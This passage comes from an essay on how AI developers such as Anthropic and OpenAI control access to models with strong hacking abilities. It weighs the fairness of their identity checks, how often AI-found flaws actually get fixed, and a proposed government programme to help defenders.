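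Axios also pointed out that selective access gives developers "the best of both worlds" because they keep dangerous abilities away from attackers and still make money from them. Scarcity is also good publicity, as Schneier complained about Glasswing. A careful company and one that wants its product to look powerful might both announce that a model is too dangerous to sell, so the announcement is poor evidence of either motive.

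The companies' later actions are better evidence, and they fit the safety explanation fairly well. Anthropic lost sales for two months by withholding Mythos Preview from the public, and it has widened access several times since. A firm that wanted scarcity for its own sake would have had little reason to accept applications from individual maintainers. But the companies still have a commercial interest, because free credits bring in customers who may pay later, and security firms that build products on Mythos will find it costly to switch.

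OpenAI responds to the kingmaker charge with identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Identity checks are fairer than lobbying because applicants don't need contacts at the company, but automated checks can be unfair in other ways.

Individuals can do little when OpenAI refuses them access. According to its troubleshooting page, support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, though some applicants get another attempt. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Approved individuals lose access if their account security or plan no longer qualifies, and fixing the problem does not automatically restore access. OpenAI also removed access from some Daybreak Blue users because of a fault in its verification process.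 It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

Companies follow a different path, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes as a business check by Persona followed by internal reviews of eligibility and suitability. It gives no time limit for these steps, so a company can't tell when a delay amounts to a refusal, though a large customer can ask its account team.

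The developers have good reason to keep some details secret, since explaining each refusal in detail would teach impostors how to pass. They could still publish how many people apply, how many get in and how long decisions take, broken down by region and type of applicant, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to do so. Those figures would help impostors very little and would show whether small firms fail the checks more often than large ones.

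Open release removes the gatekeeper but leaves some inequality, since a bank can buy the server that K3.1 Pro needs and a freelance researcher probably can't. It also puts people at risk without giving them a say, since a clinic that never downloads the model can still be attacked by someone who has.

### From managing access to promoting it

Kale (2026) writes in *The waitlist is not the control* that "Vendor admission is not enterprise readiness". Even if admissions were fair, an approved organisation would still need people who can check findings, write fixes and install them without breaking anything.

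*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which people checked AI findings before any reached the maintainers. Thousands of initial findings led to 99 confidential reports across six open-source projects. The German site KIberblick, which runs its own AI search for flaws, also checks each finding and attaches reproducible proof before a maintainer sees it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects.

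By contrast, Anthropic's dashboard shows that maintainers had acknowledged about 71% of its reports by November 2 but had released fixes for only one in eight. KIberblick is describing its own, much smaller service, and its projects may have been easier or had longer to respond. Still, a gap that wide suggests that careful checking helps, at least while there are few enough reports for people to check.

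The model supports the same conclusion. With a 90-day mean repair time, admitting 40% of defenders instead of 20% cuts the average exposure from 74 days to 59. Halving everyone's repair time while still admitting only 20% cuts it to 36 days. However, the model leaves out costs, and halving repair times across thousands of organisations would probably be much harder than approving more applications.

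Ee led the IAPS report that set out the choice between promoting, managing and denying access. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) now argue that managed access gains time but is not a plan for using it. They say it also slows the spread of useful technology, makes developers' claims harder to verify and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They propose a three-stage, government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort that sped up COVID-19 vaccines.

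The first is triage, which means deciding whom to help first. One approach is to start with companies that serve many customers, such as cloud providers and firms that run security for others, and another is to start with sectors where a failure would do the most damage, such as water and energy. The two approaches can produce quite different lists. So far the developers have mostly favoured companies with many customers, through Glasswing and their partner programmes, although OpenAI's credits and Anthropic's infrastructure programme target the sectors where failure would do the most damage.

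The second is translation, or turning a model into a tool that works in a particular setting. A national laboratory could build a digital twin, a simulated copy of a water plant's control system, so that engineers could test a defensive tool without endangering the water supply. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on a similar project for hospitals. Security vendors have little reason to build products for small customers with unusual equipment, so governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard.

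The third is distribution. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside the organisations that need help, and perhaps creating a national service programme to train them. This would help with the shortage of skilled staff, which credits do not address. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, $1 billion would pay for 4,000 for a year. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge is largely model access, which probably costs the company less than the list price.

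Developers have adopted parts of the plan since June. Anthropic promises on-site engineers for companies that protect infrastructure. OpenAI works with the security firm Trail of Bits on Patch the Planet, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Vetted access can therefore include help after admission, without the government having to run it.

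The harder objection is that defenders may not have enough time. Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag of open-weight models at about eight months. Building a digital twin, testing a tool on it and persuading a cautious hospital to install the result could easily take longer. In that case, most of the benefit would come with later models, because the tools and trained staff would already be in place for the next jump in hacking ability.
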